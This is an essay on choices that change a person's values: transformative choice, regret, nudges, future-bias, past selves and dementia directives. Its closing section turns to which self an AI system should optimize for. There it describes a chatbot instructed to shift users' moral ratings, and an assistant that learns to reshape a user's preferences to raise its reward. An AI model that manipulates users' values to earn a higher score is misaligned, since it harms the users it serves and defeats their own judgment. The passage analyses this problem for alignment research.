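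Paul suggests that people can choose partly for the sake of discovery. Rushton's *Reading L.A. Paul's Transformative Experience* quotes Paul's remark that even choices that bring hardship "are not without revelation", since people find out what it is like to live with the results and with the preferences they develop. Someone might then adopt a child to find out who they would become. That motive is reasonable, but it belongs to the present self and doesn't settle how much the self they discover should count. It could also support not adopting, since a person may want to discover what forty childless years are like.

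### "I'll be glad I did it"

People often decide by imagining how they will feel afterwards. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, describes choosing one evening between working on a philosophy paper and going to a film. She realized that she would be glad the next day if she worked, so she concluded that she should. Pettigrew describes someone reasoning the same way about going for a run instead of watching a film at home. In both cases the reasoning seems sound.

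Pettigrew considers the case of Deborah, who wants a baby and has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, there will be no such risk, but she will have a different child, from a different egg and sperm. If she conceives now, she will come to love the child she has and will not wish for another in its place. She will therefore be glad she didn't wait, but that seems a terrible reason to conceive now.

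Deborah would be glad whichever option she chose, so the argument supports both. Harman accepts that this shows something has gone wrong, but thinks it doesn't show what. Someone could still draw the weaker conclusion that both options are reasonable, as people do when they say "you can't go wrong". Harman's counterexample is a girl of fourteen who is thinking of conceiving. She would love the child she had now, and would equally love a child she had in her twenties, but it still isn't reasonable for her to conceive at fourteen.

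Harman traces the mistake to a principle she calls *Reflection for Desires*, which is related to the one Arntzenius defends. According to this principle, if a person reasonably expects to have a reasonable preference later, and won't be in a worse position to judge by then, she should have that preference now. Harman thinks the principle is false because what people can reasonably prefer depends partly on whom they love. A woman who had a child at fourteen can accept that her life would have gone better if she had waited, and still reasonably prefer having had her daughter. A girl deciding whether to wait has no daughter to love, so she lacks that reason for the preference.

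On this account, the mother's judgment is sound, since she is well informed and love hasn't clouded her thinking. Harman makes the same point about parents deciding whether a deaf baby should have a cochlear implant. If they decline, they may later love an adult whose character was shaped by deafness, and reasonably not wish that person were different. Harman thinks they should choose the implant anyway, because she believes the limits deafness places on a life outweigh its distinctive benefits. She acknowledges that this is controversial, but her objection to the reasoning doesn't depend on it. Even if declining is the better choice, the parents' future gladness is not the reason.

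Harman still thinks future gladness is usually a sign that a choice is best, but that several things can undermine it. The gladness may be unreasonable or rest on misleading evidence. It may come from love for a particular person, or from being unable to identify with who one would otherwise have been. None of these applies to her evening's work. The last seems to apply to her example of a person who joins the army reserves and comes to prize the toughness and respect for authority that the army instils.

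The philosopher Caspar Hare urged on Harman a simpler rule, that people may not justify a choice by any fact that depends on their making it. This would rule out appeals to the verdict of any judge whom the choice creates, but it would also rule out some good reasons. A diner will enjoy the soup only if he orders it, and his enjoyment is still a good reason to order it.

### Which later values to compare

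Pettigrew finds two faults in the reasoning. First, it ignores what the person values now. Suppose Deborah currently assigns a value of 2 to having the child with the illness and 10 to having the other child, and will later assign 20 to having whichever child she has. If her present and later selves get equal weight, conceiving now scores 11 and waiting scores 15. Her later selves would value their outcomes equally, so her present preference determines which option scores higher.

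The second fault is that the reasoning compares the wrong future values. Someone who is glad of a choice prefers the life she has to the life she would have had, so the same later self is valuing both lives. As in Aneri's case, Pettigrew instead counts only how much each later self would value her own life.

He illustrates this with two pills. Pill A makes people love lemon sorbet and love dark chocolate ice cream even more. Pill B makes them hate lemon sorbet and hate dark chocolate ice cream slightly less. A cafeteria offers pill A followed by sorbet, or pill B followed by chocolate. Some invented numbers show the structure:

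| Pill taken | Value of lemon sorbet | Value of dark chocolate |
|---|---|---|
| A, served with sorbet | 8 | 10 |
| B, served with chocolate | −10 | −8 |

Whichever menu the diner picks, he will prefer chocolate to sorbet, so if he picks pill A, he will wish he had the chocolate. But he should obviously pick pill A, because he will then be eating something he loves. The relevant comparison is between the 8 he gets with pill A and the −8 he gets with the other menu.

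The same distinction helps with a case Harman uses against choosing by how glad one would be. A mother of four is just managing, and a fifth child would leave the whole family considerably worse off. If she had the child, she would be intensely glad of her choice, because the thought of the child not existing would be unbearable. If she didn't, she would be only mildly glad. Suppose that with a fifth child she would value her life at 5 and a life without that child at −20, and that with four she would value her life at 9 and a life with five at 7. Her gladness, measured as the difference between the two values, would be 25 with the fifth child and 2 without, but she would value her own life more without the fifth child.

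This also suggests that it would be more useful to ask people who have already made a big decision how their lives are going than whether they would undo it. Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, argues that even if nobody can imagine parenthood in advance, a woman can decide rationally by relying on what others tell her about its value. She considers the objection that parents' testimony is unreliable because they will be thinking of how glad they are that their children exist. Asking parents whether they would undo their choice encourages them to think about this. It would also be useful to ask people who stayed childless how their lives are going.

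Harman and Pettigrew still disagree. Pettigrew's verdict on Deborah depends on his stipulation that she would value the two outcomes equally once she had the child. If caring for a sick child deepened the bond, so that she valued that outcome at 30, conceiving now would score 16 and beat waiting. Harman's explanation avoids this result because the love Deborah would come to feel, however strong, is for a child who doesn't yet exist, and so gives her no reason to prefer conceiving now. Much of the case against conceiving now may also be moral and have little to do with how well Deborah's own life would go.

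Harman and Pettigrew also disagree about the evening run. Harman treats the runner's future gladness as evidence, which he thinks is usually good. Pettigrew counts the runner's later values among those the runner is trying to satisfy, so the argument needs two more premises. The first is that the runner doesn't currently prefer the film, or that his satisfaction with the run will last long enough to outweigh that preference. The second is that he will value having run, if he runs, more than he would value having watched the film, if he watched it. Most people who say they'll be glad they went for a run probably believe both premises.

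### Regret whichever way one chooses

Hare and Hedden (2015) name the two patterns in *Self-Reinforcing and Self-Frustrating Decisions*. A decision is *self-reinforcing* if people who make it come to think it was best, as Deborah would, and *self-frustrating* if they come to think it was worst. Cheragh's choice about her novel is self-frustrating because her higher standards would make her regret writing it, but she would also regret not writing it. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist (2007) gives the example of someone who would become a perfectionist about marriage if they married, and be disappointed with their own, but would wish they were married if they stayed single.

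Such cases cause trouble for anyone who goes by the values they expect to have. Once the single person expects to marry, they should stay single, and once they expect to stay single, they should marry. Hare and Hedden discuss theories on which what people ought to do can depend in this way on what they believe they will do. Bykvist objects to a similar dependence on what people actually do. We deliberate to find out what to do, so a theory is of little use if we have to know what we will do before we can apply it.

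Bykvist thinks better information removes the conflict for people who want to marry only if they will still want it afterwards. If the single person is like this and learns that they would dislike being married, perhaps they will stop wanting it. Information doesn't remove the conflict when the desire comes from an ideal. Someone who thinks marriage is sacred may want to be married even in a future where they have lost their faith, much as an honest person can want to be honest in a future where they have stopped caring about honesty.

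Bykvist's solution uses the comparison that settles the case of the pills. It compares how much the person would favour each life if they were living it, and the better life is the one they would favour more. He assumes for simplicity that a person's attitudes stay the same throughout each possible life, so the comparison alone doesn't determine how much Deborah's present values count. But it does imply that the single person should marry if they would be mildly disappointed in marriage and miserable alone.

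Cheragh can work out her answer in a similar way. Suppose she will value having written the novel at 6 and not having written it at 9 if she writes it. If she doesn't, she will keep her present values, which are 7 for having written it and 4 for not. Either way, she will end up 3 points below the outcome she then prefers. But writing scores between 6 and 7 however she weights her present and later selves, and not writing scores 4, so she should write. If writing the novel would give her such severe standards that she valued having written it at only 1, writing would be better only if her later self had less than half the weight.

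Bykvist rejects the objection that regret is bad in itself and should therefore lower a life's score. If regret is a painful feeling, a person's attitude to their life as a whole already reflects the pain, and subtracting more would count it twice. Penalizing the gap between the life people have and the one they would prefer has odd results. Suppose an office worker would be indifferent to her life if she stayed in her job, valuing it at 0, and would value a life as a teacher at 20. As a teacher she would also long to be a concert pianist, and value that life at 100, though she has no chance of living it. Subtracting the gaps leaves office work at −20 and teaching at −60, so a life she loves would count as worse than one she doesn't care about, just because she would also long for a life she can't have.

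Dennis McKerlie (2007), in *Comments on Krister Bykvist 'Prudence for Changing Selves'*, accepts that prudence favours creating the self with the higher well-being. But he notes that Bykvist may assume in one case that comparative preferences carry no weight at all. In that case, a man would prefer being married whether or not he married, though he would hate his life if he did and love it if he didn't. Bykvist thinks the man should obviously stay single, which seems right. Harman left open whether people should always do what they would be glad to have done and would regret not doing. This case suggests they shouldn't, because the man would be glad he had married and would regret staying single.

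So regret that would follow every option gives no reason in itself to choose differently, apart from the unhappiness it causes. It may still be evidence of a poor choice. Pettigrew distinguishes coming to prefer another outcome from coming to think that one should have chosen differently. The diner who wishes for chocolate can see that he picked the right menu. Cheragh's dissatisfaction with her finished book could be better informed than his wish. If she aims to write a good book, the regret she foresees is a warning that this one may not be good. That regret is a weaker reason not to write the book if she could apply her new standards to the next one.

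### Nudges that change the judge

A *nudge* changes how people's options look without removing any of them or making any much harder to choose. In Pettigrew's example, a library cafeteria lists the healthier dishes first because people tend to pick what they see first. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who developed the idea, proposed that a nudge should leave people better off "as judged by themselves". Pettigrew takes this to mean that they would approve of the nudge afterwards if they had all the evidence, unlimited time to think and no irrational habits of thought. They must approve of the nudge itself, and not only of the choice they made, because some people would rather make their own mistakes.

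Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, separates cases where people already have clear preferences, cases where they lack self-control, and cases where the nudge creates the preference. The test of whether people are better off by their own judgment works well for someone who wants to eat healthily and needs a reminder, but less well where the nudge creates the preference. Collins (2018), in *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, quotes Sunstein's example of Mary, whose default health plan is cheap and has limited coverage. She is content with it but would have been equally content with a different default.

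In 2019, Paul and Sunstein raised a more serious version of the problem, about nudges towards transformative experiences. Pettigrew imagines a government that nudges him into adopting a child when he would rather stay childless. He adopts, comes to love the child and approves of the nudge. The nudge passes the test only because it changed the person judging it. In *As Judged by Themselves* (2025), Paul and Sunstein say the test may give no unique answer for such decisions, since people might be happy with either choice. They think directly comparing how well people's lives go might settle some of these cases, though the lives may be hard to compare.

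An obvious repair is to require approval both before and after. Pettigrew rejects it because of a second case, in which he slightly prefers becoming a parent now and would still slightly prefer it afterwards, but parenthood would make him value his whole life far less. He gives the two cases these values:

| Case | Self | Value of parenthood | Value of staying childless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy parent | Before | 8 | 12 |
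| Happy parent | After adopting | 128 | 4 |
| Happy parent | After not adopting | 8 | 12 |
| Unhappy parent | Before | 128 | 120 |
| Unhappy parent | After adopting | 12 | 8 |
| Unhappy parent | After not adopting | 128 | 120 |

The unhappy parent would approve of the nudge at both times, but it would take him from a life he values at 120 to one he values at 12.

### Pettigrew's replacement test

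Pettigrew proposes taking the weighted average of the values of all a person's selves, both before and after the choice. A nudge is legitimate if both averages favour the option it encourages. Suppose a man deciding whether to adopt gives his present self three quarters of the weight and his later self a quarter. In the unhappy case, parenthood scores 99 and staying childless scores 120, so the government should not nudge him to adopt. In the happy case, parenthood scores 38 and staying childless scores 12. If he afterwards gives most weight to the parent he has become, parenthood also scores higher then, and the nudge is legitimate.

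That result is awkward because the happy parent was the case that made the original test look wrong. Pettigrew can reply that the man's own weights favour adopting, so the nudge helps him do what he already has most reason to do. But this depends almost entirely on the value of 128 that he would later give parenthood. With that figure, adopting comes out ahead if the later parent gets only a little over a thirtieth of the weight. If he would value parenthood at 20 instead, it would score 11 with the original weights, and the nudge would be illegitimate. A nudge that made people enthusiastic would therefore pass more easily than one that made them merely content, and a company whose AI system changed what its users wanted could exploit this.

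The result is also hard to reconcile with Pettigrew's treatment of Fernando, whose later self is given less weight as his values become more extreme. If the parent's weight fell in the same way, the nudge might well fail. Perhaps a parent's love should count for more than a pensioner's wish to keep his money, but the distance between the selves' values doesn't explain why.

Even where the test gives the right answer, a government may be unable to apply it, because people rarely talk about how much weight they give their future selves. Pettigrew suggests an official could infer it from what someone says, what they have chosen before, and how other people choose. A man who says he can't recognize himself in the father he would become probably gives that father little weight.

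Many people have never settled on any weights. Pettigrew thinks a nudge is legitimate for them only if there is strong evidence that they would settle on weights that favour it both before and after the nudge. If they would have chosen to stay childless, the government must not nudge them into parenthood. He objects to letting a government shape what its citizens want, which he compares to party propaganda in schools. He doesn't base this objection on autonomy. On a common view, people are autonomous if they endorse their aims on reflection, and the new parent does endorse his.

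Other philosophers do appeal to autonomy. Farbod Akhlaghi argued in 2023 that people have a right to "revelatory autonomy" in transformative choices, so others may interfere only when something outweighs that right. *Is There a Right to Revelatory Autonomy?* (2025) disputes this, arguing among other things that the account does no better than its rivals on questions of what we can know.

The test also requires a view about which ways of thinking are irrational. Suppose someone pays £140 a month into a pension and a nudge would raise this to £200. If he refuses to pay more because he gives his retired self very little weight, an official may regard that as a mistake to correct before asking whether he approves of the nudge. Pettigrew thinks the official may treat it as a mistake if the man would change his mind on hearing the arguments. If he knows the arguments and still disagrees, the official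 should nearly always use the man's own standard. Pettigrew thinks a government that considers retirement saving its business regardless of what people think should require saving by law.

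## Whether past selves and past judgments count

When all of Aneri's selves had equal weight, her past self got a third of the say in her career. That is right if timing makes no difference to how much things matter. But then yesterday's pain should also count as much as tomorrow's, and what someone wanted at twenty should count as much as what they will want at sixty, and few people believe either claim.

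### Hoping that the pain is over

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit imagines a patient who needs a painful operation without anaesthetic, after which a drug makes him forget it. He wakes up unsure whether he has had the operation, and the nurse knows only that he either had a ten-hour operation yesterday or will have a one-hour operation tomorrow. Parfit thought most of us would hope to have had the ten-hour operation, although our lives would then contain nine more hours of pain. This preference shows *future-bias*, caring more about future pleasures and pains than about past ones.

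Many philosophers think near-bias is irrational but accept future-bias. Latham, Miller and colleagues (2024) call this combination normative hybridism in *Exploring Arbitrariness Objections to Time Biases*. According to *The Personalized A-Theory of Time and Perspective* (2020), Thomas Hurka, by contrast, thought temporal neutrality was right for some goods other than pleasure, but Parfit's case convinced him that it was wrong for pain.

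### Paying to swap and paying to swap back

Dougherty (2011), in *On Whether to Prefer Pain to Pass*, points out that future-biased preferences reverse as time passes. In his example, a patient will have either a four-hour operation on Tuesday or a two-hour operation on Thursday. She is scheduled for Tuesday, but on Monday she can pay $10 to move to Thursday. She pays, since two hours of pain are better than four. On Wednesday she wishes she had kept the Tuesday operation, because it would now be over, and she would pay another $10 to have had it. If someone could sell her that, she would have her original operation and be $20 poorer.

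Nobody can sell it to her, because by Wednesday it is too late to have had surgery on Tuesday. Dougherty therefore constructs a case in which she can act on her Wednesday preference. He assumes that she dislikes risk and will accept slightly more pain on average to narrow the gap between the better and the worse outcome. She has an even chance of getting either of two courses of surgery. On Monday the early course looks worse, because it involves five hours of pain and the late course three. So she takes a pill that would shorten Thursday's pain by 29 minutes on the early course and lengthen it by 31 on the late one. On Wednesday she can't remember whether she had surgery the day before. If she did, four of the five hours are already over, so the late course now looks worse. She takes a second pill, which adds 30 minutes to Thursday's pain on the early course and removes 30 on the late one.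 The table gives the pain in minutes.

| Course | Tuesday | Thursday, no pills | Thursday, first pill only | Thursday, both pills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 240 | 60 | 31 | 61 |
| Late | 0 | 180 | 211 | 181 |

Whichever course she is on, the two pills give her an extra minute of pain and nothing in return. Dougherty presents this as a puzzle, because disliking risk and wanting pain to be over both seem reasonable. One could blame the dislike of risk rather than the wish for pain to be over, or deny that being open to such losses makes anyone irrational, as Pettigrew does for people who discount by connectedness. But Pettigrew's defence relied on people's values changing, and this patient's values haven't obviously changed over the two days.

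Greene and Sullivan (2015) argue in *Against Time Bias* that anyone who rejects near-bias should reject future-bias too. One of their arguments concerns regret. Suppose a man can have a two-hour massage today or a one-hour massage the day after tomorrow. If he is strongly future-biased, he knows that tomorrow he would regret choosing today's massage, because it would be over and he would have nothing to look forward to. If he wants to avoid regret, he will choose the shorter massage. That seems foolish, but the fault may lie in his choosing to avoid regret rather than in his future-bias. He can foresee the regret, recognize that only the passage of time will cause it, and still choose the longer massage.

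Dougherty (2015), in *Future-Bias and Practical Reason*, gives a further argument about trading pleasure and pain for other goods. In his example, Victoria gives past pleasures and pains a fifth of the weight of future ones. She values a tidy lawn at 15, an hour of sunbathing at 10 and an hour of mowing at −10. Mowing is therefore worth 5 overall, so she sunbathes. When the hour is over, the sunbathing is worth only 2 to her. Having mowed would now be worth 13, because the lawn would keep its full value and the discomfort would count for only −2. She regrets her choice, although she has learned nothing new about either option.

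In another of his examples, Victoria decides that five unpleasant hours of clearing rubbish from a riverbank would be her fair share. After five hours, she reflects that they now matter to her only as much as one future hour, and wonders whether she has done enough. She seems to be mistaken about what she was measuring, since she set out to put in five hours and has done so, however little she minds them now. A future-biased person can judge a sacrifice by how unpleasant it was at the time and still be glad it is over. The sunbathing case is harder to answer this way, because the regret in that case follows directly from the bias. Dougherty doesn't expect any single argument to settle the matter, because many people are more confident that it is rational to prefer pain to be in the past than they are in his premises. He hopes that several arguments together will reduce that confidence.

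### Defences of future-bias

Some defenders of future-bias think the past and the future differ in a way that justifies caring about them differently. In 1959, Arthur Prior pointed out that when people say "thank goodness that's over", their relief doesn't seem to be about a date. On this view, the fact that a pain is over matters, and a few philosophers conclude that future-bias is required, not just permissible.

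Others defend future-bias by pointing to what people can control. The thesis *No tears for spilt milk* appeals to rational agency, our lack of control over the past, and emotional prudence. Worrying about pains we may still be able to prevent is useful, while worrying about other pains is tiring. This explains why people have the bias, but it is less clear that it justifies the hope of Parfit's patient, who can do nothing about either operation.

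Dorsey's *Future-Bias* (2017) offers what he calls a qualified defence of the bias, and other defenders cite it as a reply to arguments based on losing sequences of choices. He notes that future-bias is so common that many have assumed rational people can have it. But near-bias is also common, so a defender who relies on this has to explain why being common excuses only future-bias.

Brink objects that future-bias is arbitrary because it covers only our own pleasures and pains. He might prefer a small disgrace in the future to a larger one in the past, for instance. We also don't seem to care whether a distant stranger's pain is past or future. Podgorski finds serious weaknesses in most of the main arguments on both sides and suggests that direct intuitions about cases may be the best evidence we have. If they are, it matters whether people have the intuitions philosophers expected.

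### What people say they prefer

In a 2008 study by Eugene Caruso, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson, people thought they should get 60% more for boring work they would do in the future than for the same work in the past. The difference disappeared when they set a stranger's pay, as Brink would expect. But Greene et al. (2021) found no such contrast between preferences for oneself and for others. The results may differ because the other people described in Greene et al.'s studies had names, jobs and tastes, so participants could imagine being them.

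How researchers ask the question also affects the answer. In one study, participants imagined being an astronaut who eats bland meals every day except one, when the ship serves the meal they most dislike. When they rated how much they agreed that they would prefer to learn that the meal had come yesterday, or that it would come tomorrow, most preferred yesterday. When they answered on a slider running from yesterday to tomorrow instead, most preferred tomorrow. *Capacity for Simulation and Mitigation Drives Hedonic and Non-Hedonic Time-Biases* (2021) suggests that the slider made people feel they were choosing when the meal happened, and so think of the future as something that could still turn out better.

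*Future bias in action*, a 2021 study by Latham and colleagues, also found that control matters. Fewer people gave future-biased answers when the story allowed them to change the past, though many still did.

Parfit's case depends on the bias holding even when the past pain is much greater. Shardlow, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Discounting past experience and the utility of memory*, describe mixed results. In one earlier experiment, adults chose whether to be someone who had already had a painful injection or someone who still had one to come. They preferred the past injection when the amounts were equal, but typically switched as soon as the past amount was larger. In another, most people preferred ten bad meals in the past to one in the future. A third study compared ten painful events in the past with one in the future. Most adults hoped for the ten past events if they would never remember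 them, but had no clear preference if their memories were about to return.

People who say they would rather avoid a past pain may therefore be thinking of the memories, which are still to come. To separate the pain from the memories, Shardlow and colleagues asked 325 adults to choose between two pains that were either both past or both future. Participants imagined having one of two forms of a brain disease. One form required an hour of painful radiation, which they would remember after a night's sleep. The other required ten hours, which they would never remember. When the treatment was in the future, 12% preferred the ten forgotten hours. When it was in the past, 34% did, including 41% of those asked what news they hoped to hear, as in Parfit's case.

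In the second experiment, the treatment was in the past and people could say they had no preference. Of 89 adults, 47% preferred the remembered hour, 33% the ten forgotten hours, and 20% neither. About a quarter of those who chose the remembered hour would have switched only if it had also lasted ten hours, so memory made little difference to them unless the durations were equal. Of the 29 who chose the ten forgotten hours, ten explained that pain they couldn't remember had in some sense not happened to them.

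These results suggest that future-bias is real but that many people still give past pain some weight. The people who preferred the remembered hour accepted future bad memories in exchange for less past pain. They seem to have been thinking about their lives as a whole, as a neutralist would.

### Preferences a person no longer has

We can't change a past pain, but we can often still fulfil a preference that someone has given up. When Parfit was young, he wanted above all to be a poet, and this desire was not conditional on his continuing to have it. After he lost the desire, he asked whether it still gave him a reason to write poems. Brandt's example was a six-year-old boy who wants to ride a roller coaster on his fiftieth birthday but who, at fifty, would hate to. Brandt thought it would be strange for people to base decisions partly on what they wanted ten years ago, and concluded that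 past preferences count for nothing.

Pettigrew thinks this goes too far. He begins with the example of Roshni, who leans very slightly against going to university. Her late grandmother wanted her to go, and had given up painting and country walks to teach her poetry, music and mathematics. If Roshni goes partly for her grandmother's sake, few of us would call that a mistake. Pettigrew argues that we can owe something similar to our past selves. Under his *Beneficiary Principle*, a person who has justly benefited from certain sacrifices by their past selves must give those selves' preferences some weight, and more if the sacrifices were greater.

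Pettigrew applies this to Blandine, who for years wanted to play in a band and express emotions through music. Two weeks ago her values changed abruptly, and she now wants to study particle physics. On the same day, friends invite her to join a band and a university offers her a place. Her earlier selves stayed at home to practise and study while their friends went out, and without that work she wouldn't have the place. Brandt would have her ignore those earlier selves, but Pettigrew thinks she must give them some weight.

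Giving past selves some weight may not change much. Suppose her past selves value the band at 10 and physics at 2, while her present and later selves value the band at 2 and physics at 9. If the past selves have weight *p* and the others have 1 − *p*, the band scores 2 + 8*p* and physics scores 9 − 7*p*. The band wins only if *p* is more than 7/15, just under half. Past preferences are more likely to decide a close choice like Roshni's.

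The principle also has an awkward consequence for Blandine. To stop people from putting others in their debt through unwanted favours, Pettigrew counts an action as a sacrifice only if the person neither expects nor intends to be repaid. Roshni's grandmother made a sacrifice if she taught Roshni so that Roshni could choose for herself, but an investment if she taught her so that she would go to university. An ambitious young musician practises so that she will become a musician, so by Pettigrew's test she is investing in her own career and her later self owes her nothing. He avoids this by supposing that Blandine's earlier selves wanted to leave her in a good position to choose, but it seems odd that a less single-minded musician should have the stronger claim on her later self.

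The two cases also differ in that Roshni's grandmother never gave up her view of education, but Blandine gave up her view of music. If values were beliefs about what is good, this would be a reason to ignore Blandine's earlier values, since she has presumably already taken account of whatever they got right. Pettigrew, who thinks values are not beliefs of this kind, replies that each past self kept its values for as long as it existed. That reply works only if we treat Blandine's selves as separate parties, whereas Brink would say that she is one person who changed her mind.

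### The atheist who wants a priest

Suppose Bill has been an atheist all his adult life and has taken pride in facing death without religion. On his deathbed he is terrified and wants a priest. If past values count for nothing, he should send for one. Parfit and James Griffin thought this was the wrong result, and used a case like this to argue against the view that past values never count. Brandt answered that Bill's new desire might not be "ideal", in which case Bill could ignore it. Pettigrew points out that Bill would then have no values to choose by, since Brandt has already set the old ones aside.

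Pettigrew's own explanation is that Bill's values haven't changed. He still cares more about integrity than comfort, but terror is making it hard for him to act on this, much as someone who values their health may still reach for another chocolate. Bill's present values are therefore the reason he should not call the priest. Pettigrew contrasts him with Brenda, an atheist who is so moved by Michelangelo's *Pietà* on a trip to Rome that she comes to believe in God. On her way home she is fatally injured and asks for a priest. Pettigrew expects most of us to think it is permissible for her to have one, though she too used to be an atheist.

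This comparison is a reason not to give the past much weight in itself, since both people were once atheists and we judge them differently. But it is often hard to tell temptation from a change of heart, and a dying man has little time to show which it is. If Bill is torn, a friend could remind him of what he used to say. If he still wants the priest after that, the friend should send for one, because refusing would leave him frightened for the sake of a conviction he may no longer hold.

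### Dementia and advance directives

Past preferences matter most in practice when someone can no longer decide for themselves. An *advance directive* is a document in which a person says how doctors should treat them if that happens. Suppose a woman wrote in her directive that doctors should not treat a life-threatening infection if she developed severe dementia. She now has dementia, enjoys music and her garden, and has caught pneumonia.

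Ronald Dworkin distinguished *experiential interests*, such as enjoying the garden, from *critical interests*, which concern what makes a life good by the person's own convictions. He thought that when someone loses any sense of their life as a whole, we should look to the convictions they used to hold, which supports following the directive. Rebecca Dresser held that a patient's interests depend on their present capacities, and that it makes no sense to say that privacy or dignity affects the well-being of many patients who can no longer grasp them. On Dresser's view, the teacher's present enjoyment counts, but not her former ideal.

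Agnieszka Jaworska agreed with Dworkin that a person's former values can matter, but only once the person can no longer value things. A patient can still value something if they can say why it is good and recognize that they might be wrong, even without a view of their whole life. In later work she required only a lasting emotional concern for something. On this view, if the teacher still cares about her garden in this way, her present outlook has sole authority.

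Franklin-Hall (2024), in *Remaining True to Ourselves*, finds this all-or-nothing rule hard to believe. He describes Ms. Bell, who has dementia and happily gives away heirlooms that she once wanted to keep in the family. Suppose that at 85 she no longer cares about the heirlooms but still cares about pleasing her neighbours, and that by 88 she cares about nothing. On Jaworska's later view, keeping the heirlooms in the family isn't good for her at 85 but becomes good for her again at 88. It is strange that this should depend on whether she still cares about pleasing her neighbours.

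He proposes considering former values one at a time. Normally a person's present values replace the earlier ones, because the person has reconsidered and can be asked why. Someone who can no longer understand an old value hasn't revised it. As Dennis McKerlie wrote of such a patient, she "did not change her mind, the disease changed her mind." The old value then still helps determine what is good for her, along with what she cares about now.

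This works well for Mr. Amato, another of Franklin-Hall's examples, who used to insist on privacy and now wanders half-dressed around his care home without minding. The staff can close his door and help him dress without taking away much that he enjoys. The teacher's case is harder, and Franklin-Hall deliberately avoids questions of life and death because they raise other issues. But he says that former values should count for less if they rested on false predictions, and people may be too pessimistic about life with dementia. If the teacher refused treatment because she expected to be miserable, much of the reason for following her directive is gone. There is still some reason to follow it if she thought a life without understanding was beneath her, however pleasant it was. That reason has to be weighed against everything she would lose by dying, and Franklin-Hall rejects Dworkin's apparent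 assumption that critical interests always take priority.

His test also implies that Blandine's old values no longer count, because she can still understand why she loved music and has therefore revised her values. He and Brandt agree about her, though not about Ms. Bell. His account explains why people in good health seldom consult their former selves, and why their families may have to consult those selves later. Pettigrew can still say that Blandine owes her earlier selves something, but this looks more like gratitude than a fact about what is good for her.

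### What this means for weighting future selves

The asymmetry between past and future causes the most trouble for anyone who gives every self equal weight. Police work scores about 7.3 if Aneri's past self counts, but 10 if only her present and later selves do. A neutralist who leaves out the past self needs a reason why timing should matter in only one direction. They could avoid the problem by being neutral about benefits but not about preferences. Past pains would then matter as much as future ones, but since nobody can prevent past pains, this would seldom affect a decision.

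Connectedness doesn't explain the asymmetry between past and future. Parfit's patient is as closely connected to himself yesterday as to himself tomorrow, yet he would rather the pain had been yesterday. A woman of forty may be as closely connected to herself at thirty as to herself at fifty. If connectedness alone set the weights, those two selves would count equally, and Brandt would be wrong about everyone's recent past. Someone who discounts the future by connectedness but ignores the past is therefore relying on a second principle.

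Full information doesn't remove the asymmetry either. Dougherty's patient could reverse her preference between Monday and Wednesday even if she knew every fact about both operations throughout. Defenders of the fully informed self must therefore specify when that self is judging or require it to be temporally neutral, which full information alone doesn't guarantee.

For someone who gives less weight to more idealized selves, dementia reverses the usual order, because the self closer to the ideal is in the past. The teacher's former self knew more and reasoned better than she does now, as an idealized self would, but she really existed and left instructions. By Yudkowsky's measure she may also be very distant, since nobody could explain her reasons to the patient. On his view, a self that distant should have more power to warn than to command. "Don't let strangers see me undressed" is a modest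 warning, while a refusal of antibiotics takes away everything else the patient might still enjoy.

If endorsement sets the weights, Blandine may listen to the musician she used to be or ignore her. The teacher can no longer accept or reject her past self as a judge, and that past self may never have trusted the woman she would become. Some people settle the matter in advance by asking their families to go by whatever they care about when a decision has to be made. Franklin-Hall notes that this wish is itself a former value, so a family that follows it is still deferring to the past self.

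## Which self's evaluation an AI system should optimize

A family deciding for a relative with dementia can consider both her former and present values without saying exactly how much each counts. The developers of an AI system often have to be more definite. They train the system to maximize a score, and the score has to reflect somebody's judgments. If a user's judgments change over time, the scoring method favours some of that user's selves over others, whether or not the developers meant it to.

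An AI system can also change the person whose judgments it serves. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people to rate the immorality of various acts on a nine-point scale. Participants then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot instructed to change their ratings, and four with a chatbot that avoided moral questions. Where the persuasive chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from about 7.5 to 7.0, and was 6.8 two weeks later. Where it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and then to 4.7. Ratings of the other four acts hardly changed. The persuasive chatbot always argued towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way anyway, but Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this drift as the explanation.

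The researchers told this chatbot to persuade people, but a system could also learn to do so without being told, if changing people raises its score. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget this and order fast food. Suppose the developers trained the assistant to maximize her future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her health worries satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well. Alice then eats badly without guilt and is truly satisfied, though the Alice who made the first request might be horrified.

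### A model in which the person can change

Computer scientists usually describe an AI system's task as a *Markov decision process*. At each step the world is in some state and the system takes an action, which affects what state comes next. A reward function assigns a number to what happened. The system looks for the *policy*, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward. The reward function stays the same throughout.

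Carroll and colleagues allow it to change. Their *dynamic reward Markov decision process* has five parts:

- *S* is the set of possible states of the world.
- *Θ* is the set of possible states of the person's mind, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions.
- *A* is the set of actions the system can take.
- *T*(*s′*, *θ′* | *s*, *θ*, *a*) is the probability that the world moves to state *s′* and the person to mental state *θ′*, if they are now in *s* and *θ* and the system takes action *a*.
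- *R*<sub>θ</sub>(*s*, *a*, *s′*) is the value that the person in mental state *θ* puts on the system's taking action *a* in state *s* and reaching *s′*.

Each *θ* is in effect one of the person's selves. The system's actions can affect which selves come to exist, so many of them are conditional selves. Any self can evaluate any step, including steps that a different self lives through.

If one policy is best by the values of every self the system could bring about, the choice is easy. Otherwise the case is *normatively ambiguous*, and the developers need a way to score a whole history. Most of the methods that Carroll and colleagues consider have the form

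score = *v*₀ + *v*₁ + … + *v*<sub>H−1</sub>

where *H* is the *horizon*, the number of steps the system plans for, and *v*<sub>t</sub> is the value of step *t* to whichever self the developers choose to judge it. The paper compares eight such methods, or *objectives*.

### Letting each self judge its own time

The paper's main example is Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. At the next step, he is a conspiracy theorist if it shows him the theories and has his original values if it does nothing. His two selves value each step as follows.

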